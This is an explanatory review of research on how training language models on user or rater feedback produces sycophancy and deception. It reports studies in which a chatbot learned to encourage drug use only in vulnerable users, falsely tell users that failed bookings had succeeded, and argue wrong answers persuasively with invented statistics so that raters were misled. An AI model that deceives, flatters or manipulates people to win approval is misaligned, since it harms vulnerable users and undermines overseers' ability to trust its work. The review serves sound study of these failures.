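In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. The users were other language models instructed to play people and rate the chatbot's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated replies and avoid its worst-rated ones, then started the next round with the updated version.

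The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, such as drug use, and others were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. Some asked political questions that revealed their own views. The rest wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool was broken and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, leaving out risks, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

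In those tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers therefore repeated the conversations about harmful habits with a mix of users, only some of whom would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Those users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habit in them and gave nearly everyone else proper advice.

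The ratings from 98% of raters didn't stop the chatbot from learning to treat the other 2% differently, because it could tell the two groups apart and the majority's ratings gave it no information about how to treat the minority. The pattern is also hard to spot, since a random sample of 100 conversations would include two vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. Williams and colleagues point out that this is somewhat less of a risk with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it and can learn only tricks that work on the average rater.

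The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in human preference data about safety, including Anthropic's. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Second, they had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked in every task. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

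The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it. Later evidence from real users supports part of the result. Meta's chatbot became less helpful when trained on heart reactions, and Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than usual in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Neither finding shows a deployed model singling out vulnerable people.

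*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simulated raters match real ones. GPT-4o played each of about 500 people who had ranked four chatbots. On average, its rankings agreed almost perfectly with theirs (a correlation of 0.98). But it picked a particular person's favourite only 32% of the time when it held its own conversations with the chatbots, and 40% when it read that person's conversations. Chance would give 25%, and people's own scores matched their first choice 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore predict fairly well what pleases most people, but predict poorly how an unusual 2% would react.

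### More convincing but no more correct

Real raters can be misled too, even when they try hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They also saw the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The readers got $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

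After training, raters approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. The raters also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments by people with no time limit | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
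| Programming, two very simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Each reading question had two options, so raters who got 58.5% wrong did worse than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped, since readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, with invented statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tended to write. One faulty program passed every test its rater tried but only 27% of the full set.

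When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the answers improved and misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure. The researchers didn't vary the time limit, and the hurried raters only judged the finished models and supplied none of the training labels. One reward model was trained on labels from people who were told to do their best and take as long as they liked. Giving the original raters more time might help, but it wasn't enough here. The results also mean that a company can't measure its raters' accuracy once and rely on that figure afterwards, because the same raters may miss more errors as the model gets better at pleasing them.

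### How far labels favour agreement

An early analysis of human preference data suggested that raters also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the "helpfulness" part of a dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Raters also preferred truthful answers, so these two preferences conflicted when the user was wrong.

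But agreement isn't always flattery, because the best answer to a user who is right will usually agree. To try to separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the other cases the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries designed to capture different values.

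Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user had a valid point. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap fell to 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and reversed slightly in Community Alignment, to −2.3, but rose to 23.4 on Arena. Arena's gap also grew from 7.8 points in low-stakes cases to 16.3 in high-stakes cases, while Anthropic's shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

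Arena's voters ask their own questions, so some may want to hear that they were right in a quarrel. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers in the role of the user, probably with less at stake. This might explain the difference between the datasets, but so might their different prompts and answers. An Arena voter usually chooses between answers from two different models, and the more agreeable answer may also be better written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these labels, so they can't say how much flattery training on each dataset would produce.

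### Volunteers' data and paid raters' data

OpenAssistant is the best-known attempt to train a chatbot on volunteers' judgments. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, then rated and ranked one another's work. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings.

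The site gave volunteers points instead of money and published leaderboards. Writing as the assistant earned more points than writing an opening prompt because it took more work. A reply also gained points if other volunteers ranked it highly and lost points if they voted it down. Like the payment schemes that reward agreement with other raters, this system gave volunteers a reason to write what the others would like.

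Volunteers still preferred the easy work. So many wanted to write opening prompts that the site had to choose among them by lottery, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations (78%) never got past the first message. As in citizen science, a small number of people did a large share of the work. In a survey on the project's Discord chat server, 89% of respondents were men and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, and they were probably among the most active, so they may be more typical of the people who shaped the data than of the average volunteer.

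Reinforcement learning had mixed results. One 30-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 1068 in a chat comparison, against 979 for a similar model without it, but scored lower on a programming test, 0.15 against 0.20. Kilcher and colleagues note that InstructGPT had improved more consistently. They suspect this is because their reward model learned from rankings of replies written by people but then had to score replies written by a model. If so, the weaker result is little evidence about the effect of using volunteers.

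Paid datasets differ from OpenAssistant in other ways besides pay. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 separately on several qualities. They could record that an answer was helpful but partly wrong, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers could only pick the better of two answers. The three datasets also contain different prompts, and their answers come from different years and writers. If a reward model trained on one dataset outperformed models trained on the others, the cause might be a better rating form or answers from newer models rather than pay.

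### Training on different people's ratings

Training the same starting model on different labels can change its responses substantially. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), a model trained only on preferences for concise answers gave responses that were 60% shorter. However, the researchers had sorted the labels by preference, and differences between groups of people are much less clear-cut.

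Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific at £9 an hour. Each person talked to several of 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model dropped four places when only Americans' ratings were counted, and another rose seven when only Africans' were. Even when Americans had only four models to choose from, the most popular one was a person's first choice only 45% of the time. The researchers also simulated small panels that picked one model for everybody. A panel of 100 white Americans chose a model that suited the population well on average, but it tended to suit other Americans less than one chosen by a representative panel.

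Two years later, 530 of these people returned for the PRISM-X experiment. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned each person's tastes. Participants compared these two with the original model and with one given only a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which. After a single reply, 31.8% preferred the individually trained model, 28.5% the pooled one, 22.0% the original and 17.7% the one with the description.

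On a 100-point scale, the pooled model beat the original by 4.3 points, and individual training added only another 1.5, so most of the improvement came from tastes that people shared. Some of those tastes were for traits that can win approval without making a reply better. The trained models wrote longer replies, and every 100 extra characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Much of the pooled model's lead disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. An AI grader also found that training had raised sycophancy by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and efforts to seem like a friend by 0.6. People preferred replies with more of both, even at the same length. Sycophancy rose even though the raters were diverse, gave their scores for research and earned an hourly rate.

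Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness or emotional awareness. They then trained seven different models on equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

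Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, out of 100, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black raters'. Conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, so their ratings may have taught the models less about what to avoid. The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness, which may be closer to how one group rates it than to how another does. A lower score doesn't mean that the model would serve conservative or Black users worse.

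How the researchers handled disagreement between raters made more difference than which raters they asked. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained models, while taking a majority vote on each answer lowered it by 16. Using only answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by just 4, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so this left only about 260 of the 1,761 to learn from. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the differences, because averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 23 points even though it leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects the rating of one person in three who found an answer very toxic.

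### Group averages and individual raters

Differences between groups are a poor guide to how individual members rate. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues used, members of the same group agreed about toxicity at only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale like kappa. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict a person's ratings from their age, gender, race and education. They used 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, made by 2,614 people.

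Adding these details somewhat improved predictions for raters whose other answers the model had seen, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. The details had mostly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model could use the combination as an ID. Neither the details nor the ID numbers noticeably improved predictions for new raters.

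This is consistent with the training experiments. Suppose 46% of women and 40% of men would call a certain answer toxic. The best guess for any individual of either gender is "not toxic", so knowing a rater's gender doesn't improve the guess. But a thousand labels from women will contain about 60 more "toxic" labels than a thousand from men, and a model can learn that difference. A developer who recruits the right mix of ages and genders can correct such averages, but may still miss most of the variety in what people want. Recording which rater gave each label would preserve more of that variety.

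### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

A six-point difference in labels needn't stay six points in the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a developer trains a model towards high reward while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

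old probability × exp(β × r)

Here r is the answer's reward score, and β (beta) is how strongly the developer trains the model to raise that score. When β is large, a slight preference among raters can make the model agree with mistaken users almost every time. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward score 0.20 points higher than the correction. If all agreeable answers get one score and all corrections another, the model will agree 23% of the time when β is 1, 41% when β is 5, 65% when β is 10 and 93% when β is 20.

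Training can also help the user, by the same arithmetic. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, the model would agree with the mistaken user only about 3% of the time at a β of 10. If the model never agreed with mistaken users before training, this kind of training would not make it start.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such tilts in public reward models. For each factual question in a set, they wrote a prompt in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that went along with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeable replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they generated several new answers to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user rose with the number of answers generated, while on the remaining prompts it fell. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher overall and still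 make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement rising above its original level. In the example it is 0.20 points, equal to the lead that the raters' labels created. They didn't train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong, which is much easier for a trivia question than for a family quarrel.

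They also suggest that the slant will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. If they are right, feedback from end users and Arena voters needs more correction than feedback from hired raters who judge other people's conversations. This is still a conjecture, and comparing Arena's labels with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers doesn't test it, because the crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts.

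### Mixed rewards, written principles and AI judges

Developers can reduce raters' influence by combining their ratings with other signals. When Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness, toxicity fell by 16 points, compared with 24 when they used toxicity ratings alone. Meta's engineers similarly decided how much people's opinions would count when they chose the weight for heart reactions.

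Another approach is to have an AI model grade answers against written principles for what a good answer should do. This avoids tired or hurried raters, but the principles can introduce their own slant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading instructions. The researchers never mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony were to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

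For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on instructions that emphasised the value and another on instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, the gap favoured the value in some cases and its opposite in others. The experiment shows that training can enlarge a tilt in written principles as well as one in human labels, but it doesn't show how often developers write principles with such a tilt.

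A developer might tell an AI judge to answer as, say, a Black woman would, to restore some human variety to the ratings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that such descriptions moved all of a judge's ratings up or down, in a direction not reliably tied to the group described. Without the descriptions, the judges' politeness ratings averaged 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, and adding the descriptions tended to raise them closer to the human ratings. The descriptions also tended to raise offensiveness ratings, but this moved many judges further from the human ratings. The researchers could tell which changes were improvements only because people had rated the same texts.
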